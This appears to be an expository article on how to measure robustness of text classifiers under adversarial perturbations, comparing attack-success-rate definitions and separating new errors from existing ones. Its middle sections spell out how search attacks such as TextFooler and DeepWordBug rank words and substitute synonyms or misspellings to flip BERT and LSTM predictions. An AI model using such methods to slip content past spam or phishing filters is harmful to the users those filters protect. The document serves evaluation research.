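# Telling robustness failures from existing errors when testing text classifiers with changed inputs

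## Testing a text classifier before and after its input is changed

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. For example, a spam filter sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail, and a sentiment classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative ones. The category a classifier picks for a text is the predicted label. Researchers measure how often these predictions are right by running the classifier on a test set, a collection of texts whose correct labels they already know, usually because a person assigned them or because the texts came with ratings. The classifier's clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered texts that it labels correctly.

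Clean accuracy doesn't show how well a classifier handles small differences in spelling or wording. A robustness test checks this with perturbations, which are changes to an input text, such as a typo or a synonym, that the tester intends not to affect the correct label. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A sentiment classifier that uses BERT, a language model from 2018, labels the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" is replaced with "Spotless", it labels the sentence negative with 100% confidence. The sentence is still praise, so the correct label is still positive and the classifier has gone from a right answer to a wrong one.

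Suppose instead that the classifier had already labelled the original sentence negative. Its answer on the "Spotless" version would still be wrong, but it would have made the error before the synonym was added. An existing error is a text that the classifier labels incorrectly before anyone changes it. Testing hundreds of texts turns up both new and existing errors, and the answers on the changed texts alone do not show which is which. The tester has to compare each answer with the classifier's answer on the same text before the change.

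### Fixed perturbations and search attacks

A fixed perturbation applies a set rule once to every text, regardless of the classifier's output. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one rule that replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, so that "reason" becomes "reaspn", and another that swaps two adjacent letters, so that "problem" becomes "porblem". Both rules act at one randomly chosen letter in each selected word, and the experimenters set the fraction of words to alter in advance, at 5, 10, 20 or 30%.

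A perturbation with this kind of randomness can still produce a fixed result. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a tool with 68 perturbations, most of which depend only on the text, the perturbation's name, its settings and a seed, a number that determines the random choices. For these perturbations, anyone who supplies the same four things gets the same altered text, whichever classifier is being tested.

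In a search attack, by contrast, the classifier's own answers steer the choice of change. The attack tries many perturbations of one text until the classifier's answer changes or the options run out. Morris and colleagues break such attacks down into four parts: a goal (for example, any wrong label), a set of constraints on which changes are acceptable, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that decides which proposals to pursue. TextFooler, the attack that produced the "Spotless" example, works as follows, as Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe it:

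1. It deletes each word of the text in turn and records how far the classifier's score for the correct label moves. This ranks the words by their influence on the prediction. The attack then sets aside function words such as "the" and "when".
2. For the most influential word it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, and keeps those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence close to the original in meaning, as a separate language model measures it.
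3. It runs the classifier on each surviving version. If any version changes the prediction, the attack takes the one closest in meaning to the original and stops.
4. If none does, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and goes on to the next word in the ranking.

TextFooler ran BERT 166 times per text on short film reviews and 1,134 times per text on reviews averaging 215 words. Using those runs to choose which words to replace made the attack much more effective. On the short reviews, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random, while changing the same share of words and still searching among the synonyms, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

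Fixed perturbations and search attacks can use the same kinds of edit. Morris and colleagues' TextAttack software can insert, delete, substitute and swap letters as part of an attack, and a separate command makes those edits to a file of texts without involving a classifier. The number of errors will differ because a fixed perturbation tests the classifier on one changed version of each text, while a search attack tests it on dozens or hundreds.

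### The four possible outcomes

Each text in a before-and-after test has two predictions, one for the original and one for the changed version, and either can be right or wrong. With a letter for the number of texts in each cell, the outcomes form a two-by-two table:

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | *a* (right both times) | *b* (right to wrong) | *a* + *b* |
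| **Wrong before** | *c* (wrong to right) | *d* (wrong both times) | *c* + *d* |
| **Total** | *a* + *c* | *b* + *d* | *N* |

The existing errors are the bottom row, *c* + *d*. The wrong answers on changed texts are the right-hand column, *b* + *d*, and only *b* of them are new.

Let *f*(*x*) be the label that the classifier predicts for a text *x*, *x′* the changed text, and *y* the correct label. A right-to-wrong change, counted in cell *b*, occurs when *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) applies the same condition to language models that solve school mathematics problems, where the changes are new names for the characters or new formats for the numbers ("5 dollars" for "$5"), and calls each case a flip. The word is more useful for any change in the predicted label, whether or not either prediction is correct. With only two labels, the number of flips is *b* +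 *c*. With more than two, it can be larger because a prediction can change from one wrong label to another, as when a news classifier moves a sports story from "business" to "world".

Published robustness results often give just two numbers, accuracy before and accuracy after. For a fixed perturbation the table shows what the difference between them contains. Before the change the classifier is right on *a* + *b* texts, and after it on *a* + *c*:

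accuracy before − accuracy after = (*a* + *b*)/*N* − (*a* + *c*)/*N* = (*b* − *c*)/*N*

The drop in accuracy is the number of right-to-wrong changes minus the number of wrong-to-right changes, all divided by the number of texts. Texts that were right both times or wrong both times count only toward the total. The drop can therefore be small even when there are many changes in both directions.

Tran reports a case of this from tests of several language models on multiple-choice questions, in which easily confused words such as "their" and "there" were swapped. The net effect on accuracy was close to zero for every model, but each model changed around fifty answers. If all fifty changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about twenty-five questions were newly wrong and about as many newly right. Someone who read only the two accuracy figures would have concluded that the swap had no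 effect.

The accuracies before and after a perturbation give only a range for *b*, the number of texts that go from right to wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 157 of 200 texts correctly before a fixed perturbation and 140 after it, a drop of 8.5 percentage points. Then *b* − *c* = 17, where *c* is the number of texts that go from wrong to right. Since 43 texts were wrong before the perturbation, *c* is between 0 and 43, and *b* is between 17 and 60. The classifier may have made 17 new errors and corrected none of its existing ones, or made 60 new errors and corrected all 43. Distinguishing between these cases requires the results for each text.

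### A search attack on 200 film reviews

TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* works through a small run that also starts with 157 right answers out of 200. The run is useful for teaching because it involves few numbers and the page gives nearly all of them, but it does not show how current systems perform. The classifier is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, an older design that processes a text word by word. These networks were small. The one that Jin and colleagues attacked in 2019 had a single layer with 150 units, while the BERT model in the same experiments had 110 million parameters and is itself small by present standards.

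The texts are Rotten Tomatoes reviews, about 19 words long on average, each labelled positive or negative. The attack is DeepWordBug, which TextAttack lists as a search over misspellings. It inserts, deletes and replaces letters and swaps neighbouring ones, starting with the words that most affect the prediction.

Before any attack, the LSTM labelled 43 of the 200 reviews incorrectly. The software set those aside and attacked the other 157. For 29 of them it found no misspelling that changed the prediction within the limits it had to respect. For the remaining 128 it did, and those reviews went from right to wrong. Three percentages follow, each with its own numerator or denominator:

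- **Clean accuracy** is the share of all the reviews that the classifier labelled correctly at the start: 157/200 = 78.5%.
- **Attack success rate**, as TextAttack defines it (other authors divide differently), is the share of the attacked reviews that ended up wrong: 128/157 = 81.5%.
- **Accuracy under attack** is the share of all the reviews that the classifier labelled correctly both before and after the attack: 29/200 = 14.5%.

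Any two of these fix the third, because a review counts towards accuracy under attack only if the classifier was right to begin with and the attack then failed:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) = 0.785 × 0.185 ≈ 0.145

The error rate under attack is 85.5%, or 171 reviews, which overstates the damage done by misspellings. The attack caused 128 of these errors. The classifier had already misclassified the other 43, a quarter of the 171, before the attack.

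The page mistakenly refers to "the 157 successful attacks" when it gives averages. The attack was tried on 157 reviews and succeeded on 128. According to the averages, it altered 15.5% of the words, about three in a review of this length, and ran the classifier 32.7 times to find a successful misspelling.

The example is old, but the software and the measures are still in use. TextAttack's maintainers published a new version in August 2026. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) built a new attack in TextAttack and compared it with earlier ones by the target classifier's accuracy before and after each attack.

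### Why texts that are already wrong drop out

TextAttack did not perturb the 43 reviews that the LSTM got wrong at the start. In its code for the standard attack on a classifier, the goal is complete as soon as the predicted label differs from the correct one. A review that the classifier already mislabels meets that condition before the attack begins. TextAttack checks for this first and returns the result "skipped" without starting a search, so these reviews have no changed version and no second prediction.

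Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked only texts that their classifiers had labelled correctly, so that differences in the classifiers' accuracy would not confound the results. The classifier that judged the sentiment of film reviews had a test accuracy of 90%, and the one that judged whether one sentence follows from another had a test accuracy of 83%. If the researchers had not filtered the texts this way and had counted every wrong answer as a success, the attack would have had a success rate of roughly 10% on the first task and 17% on the second before changing a word.

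The price is a gap in the table. For the 200 reviews it looks like this:

| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 29 | 128 | 157 |
| **Wrong before** | not tested | not tested | 43 |

Accuracy under attack counts all 43 as wrong, which sets *c* to zero and *d* to 43. The drop in accuracy, 78.5 − 14.5 = 64 percentage points, then equals the share of reviews that went from right to wrong, 128/200. But *c* is zero only by convention. Nobody ran the classifier on misspelled versions of those 43 reviews, so we can't tell from this run how many it would have got right.

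Some of the skipped inputs might have been close to getting the correct label. In another example in its documentation, TextAttack runs TextFooler on ten film reviews and a very simple classifier that counts common words and phrases. The classifier labelled five reviews correctly, and the attack succeeded on all five, so the summary shows an original accuracy of 50%, an accuracy under attack of 0% and a success rate of 100%. The other five reviews are marked "[SKIPPED]" in place of a second label. One of them praises "a refreshingly different slice of asian cinema", but the classifier had labelled it negative with a confidence of just 52%. Three more of the skipped reviews also had a confidence of 52%. With scores this close to 50%, changing a single word could plausibly have switched one of them to the correct label.

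By default, TextAttack skips texts that the classifier already gets wrong. Users can switch this off, but a search attack still would not test for repairs, because it ranks candidate texts by how far they lower the correct label's score and so is designed to move away from right answers. To fill the bottom row, a tester needs to apply a fixed perturbation to every text in the set, including those the classifier originally got wrong.

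## What an attack success rate leaves out

In a test on 200 film reviews, TextAttack used misspellings to attack a classifier and reported an attack success rate of 81.5%. Another researcher could correctly report 64.0% or 85.5% for the same run, because researchers use the term for several quantities that differ in what counts as a success and which texts the total includes.

### Several definitions of one term

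TextAttack divides the number of successes by the number of texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, write the same definition out as a formula in a study of typos and word substitutions in Polish. In the letters of the two-by-two table it reads

attack success rate = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

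*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) defines the rate "on all correctly classified examples in the test set", for the same reason as Alzantot and colleagues.

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, use the same numerator but divide by the size of D, "where D is the test dataset". The denominator therefore includes the texts that the classifier mislabelled before any changes, and the rate for the film reviews drops to 128/200 = 64.0%.

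Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, uses "attack success rate" to mean "the difference between the original accuracy and the after-attack accuracy". On the film reviews this is again 64.0, now in percentage points. With a fixed perturbation, this difference can be far lower than the share of right-to-wrong changes. In Tran's test with easily confused words, it would have been close to zero.

Saxena attacked the same models and the same 1,000 texts that Jin and colleagues had used for TextFooler, so a reader might compare the two attacks. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. That same result is a success rate of 74.5% by Saxena's definition and 86.6% by TextAttack's.

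Other researchers count any change of label as a success. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) say an attack succeeds when it finds a similar sentence that is "assigned a different label by this classifier". *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes a success as "a wrong prediction", but its formula, *f*(*X′*) ≠ *f*(*X*), compares the new label with the classifier's earlier label, not the correct one. The wording and the formula agree when the earlier label was right, but if it was wrong, an attack that corrects the error counts as a success under the formula.

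This rate is unknown for the 200 film reviews because TextAttack skipped the 43 existing errors. It would be between 128/200 = 64.0% and 171/200 = 85.5%, depending on how many of those errors an attack could change.

The upper figure also results from counting the existing errors as successes just as they stand.

| What the "success rate" measures | Calculation for the film reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|
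| Right-to-wrong changes, out of originally correct texts | 128/157 | 81.5% |
| Right-to-wrong changes, out of all texts | 128/200 | 64.0% |
| Fall in accuracy | 78.5 − 14.5 | 64.0 points |
| Changed labels, out of all texts | 128/200 to 171/200 | 64.0% to 85.5% |
| Wrong answers after the attack, out of all texts | 171/200 | 85.5% |

A single paper can define the success rate in more than one way. Gidatkar and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on 100 sentences and recorded 45 successes, 3 failures and 52 skipped texts. The success rate is 45% by the formula quoted above. Later in the paper, they define it over the originally correct texts, which gives 45/48 = 93.75%, the figure in their abstract. Meng and colleagues also refer to "all test examples" when they introduce the rate, but to correctly classified examples when they describe their experiments.

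When a paper reports accuracies alongside the success rate, a reader can often work out the denominator. *GenFighter* (Islam, Serra and Jajodia, 2024) divides by the number of "total attempted texts", which might or might not include texts the classifier got wrong before the attack. In one of its tests on film reviews, an attack on BERT had a success rate of 75.9% and reduced accuracy to 22.1%. If both figures are shares of the same texts, BERT's original accuracy was 75.9 + 22.1 = 98.0%. If the success rate covers only texts BERT originally classified correctly, its original accuracy was 22.1/(1 − 0.759) = 91.7%. BERT's measured accuracy on the full test set was 92.05%, so the success rate almost certainly excludes texts it already got wrong.

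### Existing errors drop out of the calculation

The formula for the success rate over originally correct texts contains only *a* and *b*, so the number of existing errors, *c* + *d*, does not affect the rate. If someone expanded the original 200 reviews with 1,000 more that the LSTM mislabels, its clean accuracy would fall from 78.5% to 13.1%, but the attack success rate would still be 81.5%.

Four invented classifiers, each tested on 1,000 texts with a search attack that skips existing errors, show what this does to comparisons.

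| Classifier | Right before | Right to wrong | Still right | Existing errors | Success rate, originally correct texts | Success rate, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 380 | 570 | 50 | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| B | 600 | 240 | 360 | 400 | 40.0% | 24.0% |
| C | 950 | 450 | 500 | 50 | 47.4% | 45.0% |
| D | 550 | 50 | 500 | 450 | 9.1% | 5.0% |

The attack has a 40% success rate on originally correct texts for both A and B, but A still labels 570 texts correctly after the attack, while B labels only 360 correctly. This difference comes entirely from clean accuracy, which was 95% for A and 60% for B.

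C and D both give 500 right answers under attack. The attack turned 450 of C's right answers into wrong ones but only 50 of D's, and D's other 450 errors existed before the attack. Accuracy under attack therefore measures how many answers a user can rely on during an attack, but not how much harm the perturbations did.

Dividing by all texts still hides the existing errors, and it makes the comparison of A and B worse because B now looks more robust, at 24% against 38%. This rate counts only correct answers that become wrong, so it can never exceed a classifier's clean accuracy, and a poor classifier gets a low rate even if it is not robust.

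Published results contain similar cases. Gidatkar and colleagues attacked a BERT model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Before the attack, it got 48 of 100 right, about what guessing would achieve, and the attack's success rate was 93.75%. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, ran the same attack against BERT on the same collection of reviews, but their model's accuracy fell from 91.54% to 6.59%. That works out to a success rate of 92.8%, less than a percentage point below the rate for the first model.

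*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) includes two classifiers whose ranking depends on whether they are compared by attack success rate or by accuracy after the attack. Each was tested on 498 texts with TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with synonyms. The first classifier labelled 236 texts correctly before the attack and lost 128 of them, a success rate of 54.2%, which left 108 correct, or 21.7% of all texts. The second started with 454 correct and lost 335, a success rate of 73.8%, but kept 119, or 23.9% of all texts. The first does much better by success rate but ends with fewer correct answers, because it had already mislabelled 262 texts before the attack.

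A success rate of zero needs the same care. Gidatkar and colleagues report one for RoBERTa, another language model, and call it "complete resilience". The attack skipped 13 of the 20 inputs because RoBERTa's answers were already wrong, and failed on the other seven. Seven attempts are too few to support that description, because an attack that works a third of the time would still fail all seven times in about 6% of such tests.

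One of the models that Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained to detect cyberbullying in Polish tweets gave every message the same label. Its accuracy was 86.6% because that share of the messages had that label. Its attack success rate would have been zero on any number of texts, since no perturbation could have changed its answer. The researchers left it out of their further experiments. If they had kept it, the problem would not have been visible from its clean accuracy or its success rate, but it would have been obvious from its existing errors, which included every message in the other category.

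Wang and Lin excluded generative language models such as Llama 3 8B for a related reason. In preliminary tests, these models did worse than BERT and its relatives on unchanged texts. Wang and Lin argue that a low attack success rate against such a model is misleading unless the reader also sees its accuracy before the attack.

### What papers of 2025 and 2026 report

Recent papers do not share a convention for the denominator of an attack success rate, and many do not state the one they use. Chrabąszcz and colleagues state theirs in full. So does *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that choose from a list of options, with tasks that include spam detection and sentiment. For each model, it counts only the samples that the model got right before the attack. But its main table gives the size of each pool of samples, 1,332 in all, and not the number each model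 got right, so a reader cannot convert the percentages back into counts.

Lan and colleagues also distinguish between sample-level and candidate-level success rates. Their pool holds 10,093 changed versions of the 1,332 samples, an average of about 7.6 per sample. At the sample level, an attack succeeds if any version of a text produces a wrong answer, while at the candidate level each version counts separately. If one of a text's eight versions produces an error, the attack is a complete success at the sample level but only one success in eight at the candidate level.

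Other definitions leave unclear whether the denominator includes texts that the model misclassified before the attack. Wang and Lin describe the rate as the "percentage of adversarial attacks that successfully cause the model to misclassify", and *PivotAttack* (2026) describes it as "the proportion of successfully misclassified examples". Wang and Lin's figures are consistent with a denominator of originally correct texts. The experiments in *PivotAttack* also exclude inputs that a language model refused to answer, which changes the denominator again.

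Wang and Lin also list a "performance drop rate", the fall in performance divided by the model's original performance. For an attack that skips existing errors, this equals the success rate. On the film reviews, both are (78.5 − 14.5)/78.5, or 81.5%.

The usual definition of attack success rate doesn't fit when a text can have several labels at once. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) instead uses the average share of a text's predicted labels that disappear after the attack. A text that loses one of two labels contributes 50%. The labels counted are those the classifier predicted for the unchanged text, so losing a wrong label counts as much as losing a right one.

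Some researchers report accuracy instead. The strongest attack that Singh and colleagues tested lowers one small neural network's accuracy from 76.83% to 5.82%. That is a success rate of 92.4%, provided that existing errors count as wrong in both figures.

That condition does not always hold, because papers differ in which texts they count when calculating accuracy under attack. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) defines it as the "fraction of adversarial documents still assigned their correct label", and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines it as the model's accuracy "under specific adversarial attack methods". Neither definition makes clear whether texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack are counted. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, measure accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.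 On the film reviews, their method would give 29/157 = 18.5%, while TextAttack gives 29/200 = 14.5%.

"Accuracy" does not always mean the share of texts classified correctly. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the average of the classifier's prediction scores. In one of its tests on hotel reviews, the attack changed the predicted label of half the texts, but this "accuracy" only fell from 32.09% to 32.05%.

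Two of the 2025 papers report enough figures to avoid these difficulties. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) gives original accuracy, success rate and accuracy under attack. In one row, these are 78.0%, 25.4% and 58.2%. Since 0.780 × (1 − 0.254) = 0.582, readers can confirm that the success rate was calculated only on texts the model classified correctly before the attack. The phishing study gives the numbers of successful, failed and skipped attacks, from which readers can calculate all three percentages.

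### The counts that recover every definition

For a search attack that skips existing errors, those three counts are the minimum to report. Readers can use them to calculate every rate in the film review table except the share of changed labels.

When a tester applies a perturbation to every text, including the existing errors, the smallest sufficient set has five counts: *a*, *b* and *c* from the two-by-two table, *d*₁ for texts that were wrong both times with the same label, and *d*₂ for texts that were wrong both times with two different labels. With *N* for the number of texts, each definition is then a short calculation:

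| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Success rate over originally correct texts | *b* / (*a* + *b*) |
| Success rate over all texts | *b* / *N* |
| Fall in accuracy | (*b* − *c*) / *N* |
| Share of texts whose label changed | (*b* + *c* + *d*₂) / *N* |
| Share of texts wrong after the change | (*b* + *d*₁ + *d*₂) / *N* |

With only two labels, *d*₂ is always zero, so four counts are enough. If a test tries several versions of each text, readers also need the number of versions made from originally correct texts and the number of those versions that the classifier got wrong to calculate the candidate-level rate.

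## The case for counting every wrong answer under attack

After a search attack, some of a classifier's wrong answers are new and others are existing errors. One view is that a tester should count both equally, because a wrong label does the same harm to the person relying on it whether or not the attack caused it.

### The argument from harm to users

Suppose a phishing email reaches an employee because a filter labelled it legitimate. She may lose her password whether a misspelling caused the error or the filter would have made it with correct spelling too. She cares about how many phishing emails arrive while someone is trying to get them past the filter.

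In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, even if it did not start as something the model handled correctly. Spammers, for example, often write a message from scratch to get past a filter. Such a message has no original to compare it with, so a test can only check whether the filter stops it.

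Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will get the input wrong anyway. TextAttack's documentation tests an LSTM on 200 film reviews, and this attack would succeed on 43 of them, or 21.5%. A test that counts only right-to-wrong changes would record no successes. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made models less accurate on unchanged inputs, and so more vulnerable to this attack. Most of those defences were for image classifiers, but the argument applies equally to text.

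TextAttack skips existing errors on the grounds that "the input already fools the model". On this view, that is a reason to count them.

Subtracting accuracy under attack from 100% gives the share of all texts that end up with a wrong label, including those the model already got wrong. Jin and colleagues report accuracy under attack directly below the original accuracy. On a fake-news task, for example, BERT's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%, so its share of wrong answers rose from 2.2% to 80.7%. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark, applies the same principle to mild perturbations such as common misspellings. It scores a model by its worst result across several versions of each text, including the original, so a model's robustness score can never be higher than its accuracy.

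### Robust error as a sum of two parts

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the errors under attack into two parts. In their setting, an attacker can move an input by any distance up to a limit ε. For text, the equivalent is the set *S*(*x*) of texts that an attacker may submit in place of an original text *x*. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, use every text within *k* single-character insertions, deletions or replacements of *x*. This set includes *x* itself, which is zero edits away.

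With *f*(*x*) for the predicted label and *y* for the correct one, the definitions are:

- **Natural error** is the share of texts that the classifier gets wrong as they stand: *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*.
- **Boundary error** is the share that it gets right as they stand but wrong in at least one allowed version: *f*(*x*) = *y*, and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* for some *x′* in *S*(*x*).
- **Robust error** is the share for which at least one allowed version gets a wrong label: *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* for some *x′* in *S*(*x*).

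Boundary error is named after the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one label from those that get another. An attack can turn a right answer into a wrong one only if the input is close enough to the boundary for an allowed change to move it across. Zhang and colleagues define the term for two labels, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) extends it to any number of labels.

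The three quantities are related as follows:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of texts that the classifier gets wrong in their original form. These texts count towards robust error before the attacker does anything, because each original text *x* belongs to its own set *S*(*x*). A text that the classifier gets right in its original form counts towards robust error only if the classifier mislabels some other version in *S*(*x*). Boundary error is the share of texts that count in this second way. No text can count in both ways, so robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error.

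The derivation depends on the unchanged text being one of the allowed inputs. This is reasonable for an attack, because anyone who can send an altered text can also send the original. The definitions also assume that *y* is still the correct label for every text in *S*(*x*).

In the two-by-two table of results before and after the change, natural error is (*c* + *d*)/*N* and boundary error is *b*/*N*, the right-to-wrong share of all texts. For the 200 film reviews, the sum is

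21.5% + 64.0% = 85.5%

or 43 existing errors and 128 new ones.

The natural error here is an exact count, but 64.0% is only a minimum for the boundary error, because the attack found no successful misspelling for 29 reviews and a better search might find some. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) likewise notes that an attack on an image classifier gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may exist.

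Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by checking every possible one-character edit. They tested small networks that sort news articles by topic, and one article could have up to 85,686 versions. Their most accurate design labelled 74.80% of articles correctly before any edit and 62.07% correctly in every version. Its robust error was therefore 37.9%, made up of 25.2% existing errors and 12.7% errors that appeared only after an edit. Existing errors were two-thirds of the total, compared with a quarter for the film reviews.

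Checking every two-character edit would have taken too long, so the two-character test used a search attack, which lowered accuracy to 46.47%. The natural error was still 25.2%, but the boundary error was now at least 28.3%.

### Two classifiers with opposite faults

Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which the total is misleading. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into strips of width ε. The correct label alternates between negative and positive from strip to strip, starting with negative, and an attacker can shift any number by up to ε.

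One classifier has learned the pattern perfectly and labels every unshifted number correctly. But every number is within ε of a neighbouring strip, so the attacker can always change the classifier's answer. The other classifier labels every number "positive", so it is wrong about half of them, and no shift can change its answer.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
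| Follows the pattern | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The classifier that ignores its input has a lower robust error than the one that follows the pattern. The totals also don't show how each classifier should improve. The one that follows the pattern is already fully accurate on unchanged inputs but should give more stable answers, while the constant one is perfectly stable but hasn't learned the task.

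The example penalizes the accurate classifier for correct answers. When a number is shifted into the next strip, its correct label becomes the opposite one, so the classifier is right to change its answer. The new answer counts as an error only because the definition keeps the original label.

Something similar happens with real text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier in the ordinary way. It labelled 89.0% of sentences correctly, but their method could not prove that any of those answers would survive an attack. Its natural error was 11.0%, and its boundary error could be anything up to 89.0%, since failing to prove that an answer is stable does not show that an attack would succeed. They then trained another version with a heavy penalty for sensitivity to edits. It labelled 56.2% of sentences correctly, and they could prove that no allowed edit would produce a wrong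 label for 55.7%. This version had a natural error of 43.8% and a boundary error of at most 0.5%, but its answers hardly depended on the input. A classifier that gave every sentence the same label would have scored 55.7%.

A classifier that always predicts the same label can look excellent when that label is much more common than the other. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' constant cyberbullying detector would have had a robust error of only 13.4% under any attack that left the correct labels unchanged, and all of those errors would have existed before the attack.

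### Whether to fix accuracy or stability

The main objection to counting every wrong answer under attack is that developers can't tell from the total what to fix. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a study of attacks on image classifiers, argues that a model's initial performance affects robust accuracy "as much as the intrinsic robustness", so it instead measures the share of answers that an attack changes.

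Those who favour reporting the total can reply that testers should publish both parts alongside it. A developer can then estimate what each kind of repair would achieve. TextAttack's documentation mentions spellcheckers as a possible defence against misspellings. If a spellchecker undid every misspelling in the film reviews, the boundary error would disappear and the robust error would fall from 85.5% to 21.5%.

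Suppose instead that retraining corrected all 43 existing errors, but the attack still succeeded on 81.5% of the texts that the classifier got right. The robust error would then fall only to 81.5%. Correcting an existing error lowers the total only if the attack then fails on that text. Otherwise, the text counts as a boundary error instead of a natural error.

For the news classifier, the better repair is the opposite one. One-character edits could overturn 17.0% of its right answers (12.7/74.8).

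| Classifier | Robust error now | If every right answer were stable | If every original answer were right but no more stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 85.5% | 21.5% | 81.5% |
| News articles | 37.9% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

The last column assumes that the corrected answers would be as easy to overturn as the others. They might be easier, because these texts were already difficult for the classifier.

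Some researchers already report enough to separate robustness failures from existing errors. For example, *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports performance on the original texts, performance on the changed texts, and the proportion of correct predictions that became incorrect.

Zhang and colleagues use the two parts to train classifiers, with a setting that controls how much weight stability gets relative to accuracy. In one experiment on a standard set of small photographs, they compared ten weights. From the lowest weight to the highest, robust error fell from 73.5% to 49.4%. Boundary error fell from 64.8% to 31.1%, but natural error rose from 8.7% to 18.3%. Robust error alone would show only an improvement, even though users who were never attacked would see more than twice as many errors.

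How much this matters depends on how often attacks happen. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, sets out his own view in a separate passage of their paper. He argues that in most cases it is too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. If a share *p* of inputs comes from attackers, the expected error is

(1 − *p*) × natural error + *p* × robust error = natural error + *p* × boundary error

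Existing errors count in full no matter how rare attacks are, which supports including them. Boundary errors count only in proportion to *p*, the share of inputs that attackers supply, so the two should be added at equal weight only if the system is always under attack. Zhang and colleagues compared ten weights on stability, and the highest gives fewer errors than the lowest only if attackers supply more than about 28% of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of other image models in which one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers supplied more than 7.1% of the inputs.

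The argument from harm is also a reason to treat some wrong answers as worse than others. Gilmer and colleagues note that marking an important email as spam does more harm than letting a spam email through, but robust error counts each as one mistake.

### Why the sum fails for a single fixed perturbation

When a tester applies one fixed perturbation to every text and counts the wrong answers on the changed texts, the sum no longer holds. The only input that counts is the changed text, so an existing error can turn into a right answer. The share of wrong answers after the change is

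(*b* + *d*)/*N* = natural error + *b*/*N* − *c*/*N*

where *c* is the number of wrong-to-right changes.

Suppose a classifier labels 200 texts before and after a fixed perturbation. It gets 130 right both times and 33 wrong both times, while 27 go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The natural error is 43/200 = 21.5%, and the right-to-wrong share is 27/200 = 13.5%. These add up to 35.0%, but the classifier is wrong on only 60 of the changed texts, or 30.0%. The sum is higher because the natural error includes the 10 texts that the classifier gets right after the change.

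The same offset affects tests on ready-made collections of attacked texts. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) measures language models' robustness by how much their accuracy drops from a set of original texts to a set of altered versions. Answers that change from wrong to right offset new errors, so the drop can be smaller than the share of answers that change from right to wrong.

A tester can restore the sum by counting a text as wrong if the classifier mislabels either version. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* does this by including the original in its worst case. In the example, that gives 70 texts, or 35.0%, which is the right figure if an attacker can choose which version to send. If the perturbation affects every text, as when a scanner always misreads the same letter, the classifier receives only the changed versions and is wrong 30.0% of the time.

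## The case for counting only answers that go from right to wrong

Suppose a spam filter misses a spam message, and misses it again after a tester swaps two letters in the text. The swap didn't cause the error, because the filter had already misclassified the original message. A tester can attribute an error to a change in the input only if the classifier got the original right. On this view, only answers that go from right to wrong count as robustness failures, and existing errors are counted separately.

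Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, build this into their definition of an adversarial example, which has to start from an input that the classifier labels correctly. They then split the error under attack as follows:

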